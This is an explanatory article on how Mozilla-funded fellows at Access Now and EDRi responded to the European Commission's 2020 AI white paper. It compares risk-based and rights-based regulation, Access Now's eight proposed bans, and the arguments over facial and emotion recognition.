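# Mozilla Fellows in Brussels and the debate over EU rules for AI

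## The fellows, their hosts and the Commission's 2020 white paper

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024. The first public step was a white paper (a document that sets out options for a future law), which the Commission published in February 2020 and opened to comments from anyone until 14 June 2020. Two digital-rights groups with offices in Brussels, Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), were among those who replied. At the time, the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, was paying a researcher on each group's team.

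Daniel Leufer, a philosopher, worked with Access Now, and Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, worked with EDRi. How much of the AI Act can be traced to them depends partly on what the money was for, who set the agenda, and when their terms began and ended.

### How the fellowship worked

The Mozilla Foundation funds each Mozilla Fellow, usually for ten months to a year, to work on a public-interest technology project. The kind of fellowship that Leufer and Molnar held goes back to 2015, when Mozilla and the Ford Foundation, a large American social-justice philanthropy, launched the Open Web Fellows. The organisers wrote in *Open Web Fellows*, Mozilla's report on the first year, that too many lawmakers did not understand technology and that most of the engineers who could have advised them took better-paid jobs in industry. They therefore sought to "embed" technologists in non-profits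 that already had their own campaigns and contacts. The first call drew 553 applications for six places. Each fellow received $60,000 in ten monthly instalments, plus supplements for housing, moving, health insurance and childcare. With every supplement at the top rate and the research allowance, the total would have been about $100,000, excluding travel. Neither Mozilla nor the host employed the fellows.

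For its 2019–2020 cohort, Mozilla sought three kinds of applicant: "open web activists", who would join civil-society groups; "tech policy professionals", who would work on legal and governmental solutions; and scientists, who would stay at their own research institutions. After School Africa, a website that circulated the call, described the tech policy fellows as independent researchers whom Mozilla would not necessarily match with a host. The tech policy branch dated from 2017, and the Mozilla Foundation had designed it partly to bring people leaving the Obama administration into civil society. The Foundation also funded more experienced people as senior fellows, or "fellows-in-residence".

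The new cohort started on 1 October 2019 (Mozilla Foundation, 2019), and its term was to last until July 2020. It had 29 members from more than ten countries, according to one of them, Matogoro (2019). Ten were Open Web fellows. The Mozilla Foundation called Ford the "flagship supporter" of the Open Web fellowships and that year announced a second outside funder, the Siegel Family Endowment, a New York grant-maker. Six of the ten hosts had their headquarters in Europe, so the two Brussels placements were part of a wider European presence.

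The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowships and Awards Program* (2021), an evaluation of its grants from 2016 to mid-2020, gives the best figure for what a fellowship cost. Fellowships that ended in 2019 cost an average of $117,000 in stipend and supplements, ranging from $30,000 to more than $150,000. Leufer and Molnar finished later, and the programme also included fellowships of two years or more, so the average indicates the scale of the funding rather than the two fellows' own pay. The Foundation said that "The fellow is primary; the project is secondary." It was investing in future leaders and in the capacity of the groups that hosted them. It would have welcomed a change in a particular law, but that was not the grant's main purpose.

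### The eight fellows in Mozilla's filing

Mozilla sent the Commission its own comments on the white paper in June 2020 and thanked eight fellows by name for contributing to them.

- **Daniel Leufer** (Open Web) worked with Access Now in Brussels on common misconceptions about AI. The result was aimyths.org, a website that, according to RightsCon's *Daniel Leufer*, gathers resources against eight of them.
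- **Petra Molnar** (Open Web) worked with EDRi in Brussels on AI, biometrics and surveillance in migration control.
- **Harriet Kingaby** (Open Web) worked with Consumers International, a London-based federation of consumer groups, on the unintended consequences of AI in advertising.
- **Karolina Iwańska** was a lawyer at the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group in Warsaw. The Mozilla Foundation's *Karolina Iwańska* gives her title as "EU Tech Policy Fellow". Her project was a report on privacy-friendly online advertising.
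- **Frederike Kaltheuner** had previously run the Corporate Exploitation Programme at Privacy International, a London campaign group. Werkleitz's *Frederike Kaltheuner*, a biographical note, lists her as a Tech Policy Fellow at the Mozilla Foundation itself, working on policy for emerging technologies.
- **Fieke Jansen** was a doctoral researcher at the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. Her project, which the Mozilla Foundation's *Data Wear* (2021) presents, produced guides for spotting and evading facial recognition, thermal cameras and Wi-Fi tracking in the street.
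- **Julia Reinhardt**, a former German diplomat who had worked on the negotiations over the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was a "Fellow in Residence" at the Foundation. According to MIT Technology Review's *Julia Reinhardt*, she studied what European approaches to trustworthy AI could offer businesses in Silicon Valley.
- **Richard Whitt**, a technology-policy expert with a long career in industry, looked for ways to put AI tools in the hands of users, so that they would have more power in their dealings with online platforms. He founded GLIAnet, a project to that end.

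None of the eight was a tech policy fellow with a host in Brussels. Kaltheuner and Iwańska were tech policy fellows but had no Brussels host, while Leufer and Molnar, who did, were Open Web fellows. Jansen's track is unclear. She is not among the ten Open Web fellows whom Mozilla listed for 2019–2020, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Fieke Jansen* calls her a "2019 Mozilla and Green Web Fellow" without naming a track. She may have belonged to the scientists' branch of the 2019 call, which would fit her post at Cardiff, but this is a guess.

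The projects also had less to do with the white paper than the joint credit suggests. According to EDRi's summary of her report, for example, Iwańska wanted a ban on cross-site tracking in the ePrivacy Regulation and limits on the power of platforms in the Digital Services Act package. Those were separate EU files, handled by other officials. Several of the eight seem to have commented on AI regulation alongside their main work.

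### Access Now and EDRi

Access Now is an international human rights organisation that gives technical help to users at risk, makes grants, lobbies governments and runs RightsCon, a large annual conference on human rights and technology. EDRi is a network that in 2019 had 42 member groups and an office in Brussels to lobby the EU for them. Before anyone applied, both organisations had told Mozilla what they wanted from a fellow. Their requests, which Mozilla published in the Mozilla Foundation's *What we fund*, were quite different.

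Access Now wanted a fellow to work on AI policy, an area in which it was already expanding. It concentrated on the EU because European law might set standards for Silicon Valley too. Access Now already had a position on AI before Leufer arrived, and its European Policy Manager, who would be Leufer's main contact, sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission was to draw on that group's ethics guidelines in the white paper. Access Now expected its fellow to contribute to position papers, recommendations and legal briefs, and to represent it at international meetings. Such papers normally carry the organisation's name, so it is hard to tell afterwards which ideas came from the fellow.

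In its request, EDRi described its work on privacy, state surveillance and censorship by private companies, and asked for skills such as data analysis, campaigning and web development. It did not mention AI. EDRi had hosted a fellow before. Its *mozilla open web fellow* records that Siddharth (Sid) Rao, a Ford-Mozilla fellow, joined the Brussels office in September 2016 for ten months.

Molnar had worked on automated decision-making in migration before she joined EDRi, co-writing *Bots at the Gate* (2018), a study of its use in Canada's immigration and refugee system. In EDRi's *Mozilla Fellow Petra Molnar joins us to work on AI & discrimination* (2019), she set out a plan to interview people affected by migration technology, along with technologists and policymakers, and to work towards rules for AI in migration. EDRi referred in the same notice to its "upcoming work on artificial intelligence".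 A recruitment notice is weak evidence of what an organisation goes on to do, but this one suggests that Molnar had more room to influence her host's AI agenda than Leufer had, because less of that agenda was in place when she arrived.

### What the Commission proposed

Leufer and Molnar were four and a half months into their fellowships when the European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. The Commission described AI loosely, as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power", and did not cover military uses. It aimed to promote the uptake of AI and address the risks of certain uses.

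For the first aim, the Commission proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", an industrial policy that included research and testing centres, training, help for small firms, and a goal of more than €20 billion of investment a year over the following decade. The Commission was worried about Europe falling behind. By the figures it cited, investment in AI in 2016 was about €3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5 billion in Asia and €12.1 billion in North America.

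The "ecosystem of trust" was the part about law. The Commission wanted one set of rules for the whole EU because it thought separate national laws would split the single market. It also expected regulation to help business, since it considered the trustworthiness of AI "a prerequisite for its uptake". This position is coherent, but it assumes that AI should spread, which is hard to reconcile with the view that some uses should not exist.

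New binding requirements would apply only to "high-risk" AI, and the Commission proposed a test with two conditions:

1. The sector is one in which significant risks are to be expected. Its examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, and the eventual law would contain a complete list.
2. The particular use within that sector is itself likely to create significant risks, for instance of injury, or of a decision with legal effects for somebody.

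A system had to meet both conditions. Any AI used in a hospital meets the first, because healthcare is a risky sector. Software that helps diagnose patients would plausibly meet the second as well, since a mistake could injure someone. Software that schedules appointments normally would not, and the Commission used this example to show why the sector alone was not enough. cep's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a brief from a German think tank, described requiring both conditions as a strength of the proposal, on the ground that the consequences of AI differ with both the application and the sector.

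The weakness of requiring both conditions is that a use in an unlisted sector would not count as high-risk, however harmful it was. Online advertising, which Kingaby and Iwańska were studying, was not among the Commission's examples. The Commission recognised this problem and allowed for exceptions. It would treat recruitment AI and remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database) as high-risk in any sector.

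Developers and users of high-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and human oversight, and the systems would be checked before going on the market. Other AI systems would remain under existing law, such as the GDPR and consumer protection rules, with a voluntary quality label available. *High-risk AI*, by the law firm CMS, notes that the Commission cut a fuller discussion of surveillance technology that had appeared in a leaked draft.

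### From consultation to law

A white paper has no legal force. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. It usually consults the public and studies the likely effects of its options before drafting a text. The proposal then goes to the Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each decides on its own amendments, and their negotiators meet with the Commission in "trilogues" to agree on a single version. The law passes when both institutions have approved the same text. An EU regulation, unlike a directive, then applies in every member state without a national law to carry it out.

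Outsiders therefore have two chances to influence a law. They can try to persuade Commission officials while the wording of the proposal is still open, and later try to persuade members of the Parliament and national governments to amend it.

| Date | Fellowship | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2019 | The 2019–2020 cohort starts | |
| 19 February 2020 | | The Commission publishes the white paper |
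| 14 June 2020 | | The consultation closes |
| July 2020 | The cohort's term ends | |
| April 2021 | | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2023 | | Parliament and Council negotiators reach a deal |
| 2024 | | Parliament and Council adopt the AI Act |

The whole consultation fell within the fellows' ten-month term, even though the Commission moved the deadline from 19 May to 14 June. Mozilla had expected the proposal in the last quarter of 2020, but it came about nine months after the fellowships ended. When the Commission presented it, it traced the package back to the white paper and its two "ecosystems". Leufer and Molnar could respond to the consultation as fellows, but anything they said to the Parliament or the Council about the text of the AI Act came after their fellowships.

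Not all eight fellows' terms fit the calendar. Whitt was already a fellow when Mozilla opened applications for the 2019–2020 cohort, and the Mozilla Foundation's *Data Futures Lab* also lists him as a fellow for 2021. The proposal came in April 2021, and in its newsletter for March and April of that year the Mozilla Foundation (2021) still listed Reinhardt as a current fellow but placed Molnar among the alumni.

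## Should rules depend on risk levels or start from rights?

The respondents to the white paper disagreed most about which AI systems should be subject to new legal requirements. The Commission wanted a risk-based approach, in which the requirements for a system depend on its level of risk. Access Now, EDRi and several of the fellows wanted a rights-based approach, in which the first test is whether a system is compatible with fundamental rights, whatever its risk level. Most of the proposals graded systems in some way, so the two labels exaggerate the difference. The harder questions were what should happen before systems are graded and who should grade them.

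### The case for risk levels

The European Commission argued for proportionate rules because it worried that an overly prescriptive law would burden small firms. It wanted to limit changes to "clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist". Existing law would still cover systems outside the high-risk class. With a clear list of high-risk systems, companies would also know in advance whether the new rules applied to them.

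*Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a response from the AI governance research centre GovAI, supports the Commission's view that regulation would help AI to spread. It argues that trustworthy technology would make European AI more competitive in the long run, while accidents and misuse could destroy the trust that the industry needs.

Business respondents, including the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, wanted lighter rules. According to the firm's *CIPL Submits Response to EU Commission's AI White Paper* (2020), CIPL recommended a "minimal, risk-based and layered approach" that would rest on existing laws and standards, build on companies' own accountability practices, and back both with oversight. CIPL also recommended that new rules not duplicate the GDPR.

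CIPL rejected the Commission's reliance on sectors and wanted an assessment of the particular use to decide whether the law applied. Regulators could presume that certain uses were high-risk, but a company could rebut the presumption. The assessment would also count the system's benefits and its "reticence risk", the harm from not using it. A hospital that turns down a good diagnostic tool out of caution may miss tumours. This is industry's best argument, because a list of risks alone makes doing without AI look harmless. But the company making the assessment usually wants to sell or use the system, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

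The free-market think-tank network EPICENTER observed in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission's examples of high-risk sectors, such as healthcare and transport, were also sectors where the Commission hoped for the most progress. The new requirements might therefore hold back the uses the Commission most wanted to promote. The Commission could reply that a failure in those sectors would also do the most damage to public trust.

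### The fellows' objections

The Mozilla Foundation collected the fellows' objections on one page and listed the submissions behind them. Leufer contributed to Access Now's submission, Jansen to the Data Justice Lab's and Iwańska to the Panoptykon Foundation's. Kaltheuner submitted her own, Kingaby submitted one with Neil Young of BoraCo, and Whitt wrote one for GLIAnet. The list includes nothing by Molnar, Reinhardt or EDRi.

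Leufer made the most basic objection, that the uptake of a technology "should not be a standalone goal", particularly in the public sector. He thought AI could be one option among others where there was evidence of real benefit and no serious harm. Access Now (2020) made the same argument at greater length in its June submission, which lists Leufer as one of two contacts. It accused the Commission of "a complete reversal of priorities" for making AI trustworthy in order to increase its use. Access Now wanted public bodies to compare AI with non-AI solutions whenever they bought technology. EDRi's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) rated the importance of promoting AI in the public sector at one out of five, and that of skills at five.

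The accusation was a little unfair, since the Commission also called the ecosystem of trust "a policy objective in itself". But it did not propose requiring public bodies to ask whether they needed AI at all.

Leufer's argument against "unfounded AI hype" probably came from AI Myths, his fellowship website. The Mozilla Foundation dates the project 29 July 2020, about six weeks after the consultation closed, so the submission could not have relied on the finished site, but the two pieces of work overlapped. In a draft from May, Access Now (2020) already complained of "empty mantras and myths" about innovation and an AI race with the United States and China.

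Access Now's best evidence of hype was iBorderCtrl, a project to detect lies at the border by asking travellers 13 questions in front of a webcam. The EU had spent €4.5 million on it, although the scientific evidence for lie detection was thin. A policy that measures success by uptake would count such a system as progress whether or not it worked. Access Now also linked to a comment by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, published by the Brussels research group LSTS. She argued that whether to promote AI depends on whether it does what its makers claim and whether anyone can foresee its adverse effects.

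Kaltheuner objected that a system's level of risk is not the same for everybody. For certain groups, she wrote, "any application of AI" carries "an inherent risk of discrimination and exclusion". The Commission had itself cited research in which facial-analysis software made few errors on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women, a difference that an average error rate would not show.

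Even hospital appointment scheduling, the Commission's example of a harmless system, could have this problem. Suppose the software predicts which patients will miss their appointments and double-books their slots. Most patients would notice nothing, while people with irregular shifts or no car might regularly wait longer. "Any application" is probably too strong, since a system that cools a server room seems unlikely to exclude anyone. Still, a regulator who looks only at the typical user will miss some serious harms.

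AlgorithmWatch (2020), a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, named two systems that the Commission's approach might wrongly treat as low-risk. Spanish police use VioGén to forecast gender-based violence, and Ghostwriter detects exam fraud. The concern was reasonable, because the public-sector areas that the Commission suggested for its high-risk list included neither policing nor education.

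Kingaby worried that a measure against one risk can make another worse. To test a system for racial bias, for example, a developer may need data on people's ethnicity, and holding that data creates a privacy risk. The Commission asked for representative training data and then for privacy protection, without discussing how they might conflict. Kingaby wanted the Commission to publish a "quantified and qualified theory of risk" that provided for vulnerable people and for monitoring "unknown unknowns". The monitoring was the more practical part of this request, because nobody can quantify an unknown unknown in advance.

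Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) later described a related problem in *Collective societal risks*. It was concerned that AI's effects on information and on how people think and behave can accumulate into harm to society, even where no product is defective and no individual has a legal claim.

Iwańska argued that the people affected by a system are owed an explanation. She wanted a public label, like those on processed food and medicines, that would give a system's objectives, logic and risks. She also wanted anyone affected by a decision to be able to understand the reasoning behind it, including how the system took their circumstances into account. The Commission planned to make information about high-risk systems available mainly to the organisations using them. It also planned to tell people when they were dealing with a machine, but a rejected applicant would not learn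 from either measure why the system had rejected them.

The Foundation added that the Commission would assess risk only before a system entered the market. This was only partly right, because the Commission had said that systems that learn while in use might need repeated assessments, and it expected national authorities to keep monitoring them.

Many others shared the fellows' dislike of a strict division between high and low risk. The Open Society European Policy Institute's *European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also argued against regulating only high-risk uses. In its *Response to the EC's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European consumer organisation BEUC wanted to revise and broaden the risk-based approach rather than drop it. This objection alone would therefore be weak evidence that the fellows influenced a later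 change in the law.

### Access Now's sequence and Jansen's four levels

Access Now proposed that the law should work in three steps:

1. Ban the uses that no safeguard could make acceptable. Access Now listed eight, among them indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces.
2. Require a human rights impact assessment for every other system, public or private. This is a documented check, made before and during use, of how a system affects people's rights. Whoever wants to develop or deploy the system would have to show that it does not violate those rights.
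3. Choose safeguards according to what the assessment finds. Only here did Access Now accept "a limited application for a risk-based approach".

For the third step, Access Now borrowed three criteria from AlgorithmWatch: how far the system affects people's life chances and participation in society, how many people it affects, and whether it relies on correlation or causation.

Access Now put the assessment before the grading because of its experience with the GDPR. Under that law, an organisation that processes personal data must carry out a data protection impact assessment if the processing is high-risk, but it decides for itself whether it is. A firm can therefore avoid the assessment by deciding that the risk is not high. Under Access Now's proposal, the firm would still assess itself, but it would always have to write an assessment and make it as public as possible, and people affected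 by the system could contest the findings.

Public registers and national centres of expertise would support the sequence. The registers would record each system's purpose, logic and developer, and would cover all public-sector systems and those private ones with a significant effect on people. The centres would advise regulators and help small firms with their assessments, but would have no regulatory powers. The May draft mentioned a registry only in passing. The full section on registers appeared in June as a joint demand with AlgorithmWatch, so it may not have been Leufer's idea.

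EDRi's proposal was similar. In *Recommendations for a Fundamental Rights-based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Chander (2020) asked for legal limits first and then for assessments of every system within those limits. Chander cited an article on opacity that Leufer wrote with two colleagues, and *Bots at the Gate*, which Molnar co-wrote.

Jansen kept a scale but gave it four levels. The top two covered high-harm systems, which the EU should either ban or allow only under strict control. Medium-harm systems would need transparency, public deliberation, and oversight before and after launch. Low-harm systems would face oversight only after launch. The Commission had cited a similar German proposal with five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban, whereas Jansen's lowest level still required some oversight. She left the hardest part of such a scheme, writing the criteria that separate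 the levels, to the EU.

### How each proposal would treat a credit score

Suppose a bank uses software to predict whether loan applicants will repay, and automatically rejects those with low scores.

Under the Commission's test, the software would plausibly meet the condition on use, because a refused loan can significantly affect someone. But finance was not among the Commission's examples for the condition on sector. Unless legislators added it to the list or made an exception for credit, the score would not be high-risk, and the bank would be subject only to existing law, with the option of a voluntary label. The Commission may not have intended this result, since it illustrated human oversight, a requirement only for high-risk systems, with software that rejects credit card applications.

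Access Now's sequence gives a stranger result at the first step, because one of its proposed bans covered "behavioural predictions with significant effect on people based on past behaviour", which, read literally, includes credit scores. Access Now gave predictive policing as its example and probably did not mean to abolish credit scoring, but the wording would have needed work. If the score were not banned, the bank would have to assess it and would probably find some risk. The score would then do badly on all three of AlgorithmWatch's criteria, because it affects life chances, covers many people and generally relies on correlation. The bank would need strong safeguards and an entry in the public register.

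The score would probably rank as medium harm on Jansen's scale, or as high harm under strict control. A mortgage might belong in the higher group and a small instalment plan in the lower one, but this is uncertain without her criteria. The bank would face oversight before launch in either case.

Under the Commission's test, the result therefore depends on the list of sectors. Under Access Now's sequence, it depends on the wording of the ban and the bank's assessment, and under Jansen's scale, it depends on the severity of the harm. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* notes that the EU later classed the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk.

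Existing law also proved stronger here than the fellows' side might have expected. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. This supports CIPL's claim that older laws can deal with AI. Yet CIPL was uneasy about the ruling, and warned in *Decoding Responsibility in the Era of Automated Decisions* (2024) that an "overbroad interpretation" could undermine uses of data in financial services. Relying on existing law may be more restrictive than CIPL suggested in 2020.

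The example also shows a limit of the rights-based approach. Access Now noted that existing law did not prohibit AI from discriminating on grounds such as financial status, and Chander gave credit scoring as an example. An impact assessment could show that a score disadvantages poor applicants, but it would not establish how much disadvantage is acceptable. *What rights matter*, an academic study of the consultation submissions, found that social rights were marginal in them. Respondents concerned about work and public services tended to ask for procedures, such as fair data collection or a right to redress, rather than make demands about who gets what.

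### Would assessing every system burden harmless ones?

A rule requiring an assessment of every AI system would also cover film recommendations and spam filters. Most of those assessments would find little risk, and the cost would fall hardest on small firms. Access Now answered in a footnote that the result of an assessment "could be that there is no risk to mitigate", in which case the system would need no further safeguards.

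This deals with the duties that follow an assessment but not with the cost of the assessment itself. Access Now offered small firms help from the national centres but did not estimate how long an assessment would take. A short form for simple systems would reduce the cost, but somebody would have to decide which systems qualified, which brings back the distinction between high and low risk. The form would still leave a record that others could challenge, so the proposal is defensible if the form is kept short.

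Chander instead proposed defining AI narrowly to leave out "mundane and simplistic applications". This would spare many harmless systems, but it would move the potential loophole into the definition. Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) urged caution about such exemptions in *Submission to the European Commission on "White Paper on AI"*. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, they noted that a city task force had suggested exempting spreadsheets, although automating decisions with spreadsheets had caused harm elsewhere. They also described an algorithm that matches medical graduates with hospitals without causing concern. When New York used it to assign pupils to schools, critics said it worsened segregation. Kak and her colleagues concluded that the law's scope should depend on a system's impact, whatever the technique or sector.

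Some respondents would have imposed a heavier burden than Access Now. Gupta and Lanteigne (2020), in *Response by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute to the European Commission's Whitepaper*, wanted all AI systems to meet similar compulsory requirements, whereas Access Now would have let the requirements vary with the findings. Even in Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the business case, whether the law applies depends on impact assessments. CIPL and Access Now therefore agreed that someone should assess the particular use of a system, but disagreed about how many systems this should cover and how much weight to give benefits.

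### Mozilla's filing and the procurement paper

Mozilla's own filing was milder than its fellows' submissions. Mozilla said it was "in alignment" with the Commission's objective of human-centric AI and treated the risk-based approach as a useful new tool. It asked the Commission to clarify "how, by whom, and when" risk is assessed, and suggested also using other tools, such as moratoriums. It mentioned human rights impact assessments and government registries as forms of documentation to use "where necessary", while Access Now wanted the impact assessments for every system.

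The filing accepted the risk-based approach, although several of the eight fellows Mozilla thanked for the filing disputed that approach. It included some of the fellows' concerns, including the importance of context, diversity among those who assess risk, and the right of affected groups to contest a system. The Mozilla Foundation was blunter on its page about the fellows, where it questioned the "overall feasibility" of the risk-based approach as a guiding framework.

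Mozilla also submitted a paper on public procurement with the cities of Amsterdam and Helsinki, the AI Now Institute and Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The Mozilla Foundation reported that the group was worried that public bodies were buying opaque systems they could not audit and were becoming dependent on particular suppliers. Some authorities already had guidelines for buying AI, and the group wanted to turn some of those principles into binding contract clauses that suppliers would have to accept to win a city's business.

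Amsterdam had already drafted such conditions. *Procurement conditions for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* (van de Fliert, 2021) presented them for the city under the headings of technical transparency (broadly, how the software works) and procedural transparency (broadly, how the supplier developed it). The city's own algorithms included ones for controlling parking and detecting rubbish. In separate comments, Kak and colleagues wanted contracts to require suppliers to waive trade secrecy, train officials and carry out validation studies.

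A city can apply procurement rules without waiting for a new law or settling what counts as high-risk. But these rules don't cover systems that public bodies do not buy, such as the bank's credit score. A small town also has less bargaining power than Amsterdam, which is one reason to want a common standard. According to NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, the joint paper called for the Commission's help in developing one, and the Commission later proposed minimum capabilities for algorithms, which public bodies could write into their contracts. The Mozilla Foundation's list of submissions does not credit any fellow with the procurement paper.

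## Which uses of AI should be banned?

Access Now's three-step proposal began with bans, but the Commission's white paper proposed none. In mid-January 2020, a month before the white paper was published, journalists obtained an earlier draft that raised the possibility of banning facial recognition in public spaces for several years. Leufer and Molnar had been fellows for three and a half months by then, and their hosts would not respond to the white paper until months later.

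### The leaked draft

According to Stolton's *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI ‘White Paper’*, a report for the news site Euractiv, the draft contained five options for regulating AI. The ban was part of the second, which covered public authorities and facial recognition. It would have applied to companies as well as public bodies for a fixed period, "e.g. 3–5 years", while officials worked out how to assess the technology and manage its risks. Silicon UK's *EU Proposes Five-Year Ban On Facial Recognition Technology* adds that the Commission could have made exceptions for research and for security projects. The security exception might have allowed much of what campaigners most wanted to stop.

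Commission officials favoured the other options over a ban: requirements for high-risk uses, changes to safety and liability law, and a system of oversight. Some headlines nevertheless gave the impression that the Commission was planning a ban. Drozdiak (2020), in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, quoted the officials' reason for not preferring one, that it "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". Statewatch's *EU mulls five-year ban on facial recognition tech in public areas* notes that they preferred "full implementation" of the GDPR.

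The Commission soon dropped the idea. Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition* describes a version dated 21 January that did not mention a moratorium. That version called for clear criteria for identifying individuals "in the case of mass surveillance", which suggests that its drafters saw mass surveillance as something to regulate.

In the published text, the European Commission pointed out that EU data protection law already prohibits, in principle, processing biometric data to identify someone. Exceptions have to be justified, proportionate and subject to safeguards. The Commission treated remote biometric identification as high-risk in every sector and planned specific requirements for it. It also promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify its use in public places.

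Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* takes its title from press coverage of this text. "Backtracks" is a little strong for dropping an option that officials had never recommended. The change still mattered, because a moratorium would have made police forces wait for the debate to finish, while the published text allowed them to keep using the technology in the meantime if they thought they met the existing conditions.

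### Why safeguards would not be enough

Access Now's case for banning biometric mass surveillance has four premises:

1. The law should ban a use of AI when no safeguard or remedy could repair the harm.
2. The human rights tests of necessity and proportionality help to identify such uses.
3. Untargeted biometric processing in public spaces fails those tests, whether the police, a school or a company does it.
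4. Greater accuracy or lower cost would not change this.

Access Now took much of the legal reasoning from *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, an EDRi paper of 13 May 2020 (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), along with six demands to governments, which it repeated almost word for word. Jakubowska and Naranjo both worked for EDRi and thanked Access Now for its help. This part of the submission therefore shows little about Leufer's own contribution.

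On the first premise, Jakubowska and Naranjo argued that cameras linked to databases create permanent records of people's movements and contacts. Nobody can regain their anonymity after deciding that the system was a mistake. People who expect cameras to recognise them may also stay away from a demonstration, and a court ruling years later does little to help them. Germany's Constitutional Court had made a similar point in a 1983 case about the census.

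In law, a measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim, and proportionate only if the aim justifies the intrusion. In 2019 a French regional authority wanted to test facial recognition at the entrance to the Ampère high school in Marseille, to keep out intruders and shorten queues. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, accepted the aim but said identity badges would achieve it. A court in Marseille also ruled against the plan, partly because pupils could not freely consent to something their school asked of them.

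The school is an easy case because it could use badges instead. No similar alternative would pick out a murder suspect in a crowd, so EDRi turned to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which does not allow a measure to violate the "essence" of a right, however good the aim. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violated the essence of privacy. Jakubowska and Naranjo reasoned that blanket face-scanning must violate it too.

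This is plausible, but the cases they cited do not settle it. They acknowledged in a footnote that in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the same court had held that a law requiring the storage of everyone's communications metadata (who contacted whom, and when) left the essence of privacy intact, because it did not cover content. A record of who walked past a camera and when resembles metadata at least as much as it resembles the content of a letter. The court still struck down the law as disproportionate, so EDRi could lose the argument about essence and win many cases. But the result would then depend on the aim and safeguards in each case, which is a weaker basis for a complete ban.

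Some invented numbers help illustrate the fourth premise. Suppose cameras at a railway station compare 100,000 passengers a day with a photograph of one suspect, and wrongly match one passenger in 1,000. The police would stop about 100 innocent people a day. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 100,000, the police would wrongly stop about one person a day, but the system would still scan all 100,000 faces. It would also be better at following protesters or members of a minority. Jakubowska and Naranjo therefore wrote that a system that is "100% accurate" can be "even worse". This holds if the scanning itself is the main harm, but for someone who worries mostly about wrongful stops, the more accurate system is a large improvement.

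Jakubowska and Naranjo believed that biometric mass surveillance was already illegal, but that the EU needed a ban because existing law was poorly enforced. At least 15 European countries had experimented with such technologies in public spaces, and data protection authorities lacked money and political support. The same authorities would probably have to enforce a ban, but a flat rule is easier to enforce than a proportionality test that every police force can dispute.

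### The eight uses on Access Now's list

In the May draft of its submission, Access Now named only biometric technologies in its heading on bans. By June it wanted the EU to ban eight uses of AI:

- indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public spaces or through wearable devices;
- AI as the sole means of deciding who gets essential public services, with social security, policing and migration control as examples;
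- systems that claim to identify emotion, mood, behaviour or sensitive traits such as race, gender and disability, when used in essential services;
- predictions of people's behaviour that significantly affect them, as in predictive policing;
- AI at national borders, or in tests on marginalised groups such as undocumented migrants;
- autonomous lethal weapons and other systems that identify targets for lethal force;
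- general-purpose scoring of citizens or residents;
- applications that rest on flawed science, such as inferring sexual orientation from photographs of faces.

Access Now argued in detail only against biometric surveillance and flawed science. It applied its general test, that no safeguard could fix the problem, to the other uses without showing how each one met it. The proposed ban on AI at borders was worded too broadly. Read literally, it would cover the automated airport gates that compare a traveller's face with a single stored image, a check the European Commission had carefully distinguished from searching a database for a match. The proposed ban on AI as the sole decision-maker was too narrow, because it could easily be avoided by having an official approve every result without reading it.

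On 4 June, EDRi published a list of seven red lines, worded almost the same as Access Now's. Chander, its lead author, left out Access Now's item on flawed science and named predictive policing rather than behavioural predictions in general. She also wrote that settling the red lines would take more research and public debate, so the list was more of an opening proposal than a draft law.

Because Access Now helped with Chander's paper, it is hard to tell which organisation wrote which item first. Both organisations cited *Bots at the Gate* in a footnote to support the ban on AI at borders. That is the clearest sign of either fellow's research in the two lists, although the study predates Molnar's fellowship. The item on flawed science would fit Leufer's work on AI myths, but that connection is a guess.

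### Systems that rest on false science

Access Now would object to face-scanning in a station even if the software identified everyone correctly. It objected to emotion recognition on the grounds that the software does not measure what its makers claim.

The main evidence was a 2019 review in which the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues examined more than 1,000 published findings on facial movements and emotion, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns*. On average, people scowl only about 25 percent of the time when they are angry, so software that looked for scowls would miss anger roughly three times in four. It would also raise false alarms, because people may also scowl when concentrating, as Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* notes in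 describing a later study by Barrett and others. In the 2019 review, Barrett and her colleagues concluded that the science of emotion was "ill-equipped to support" the technology companies' plans, a passage that both Access Now and EDRi quoted.

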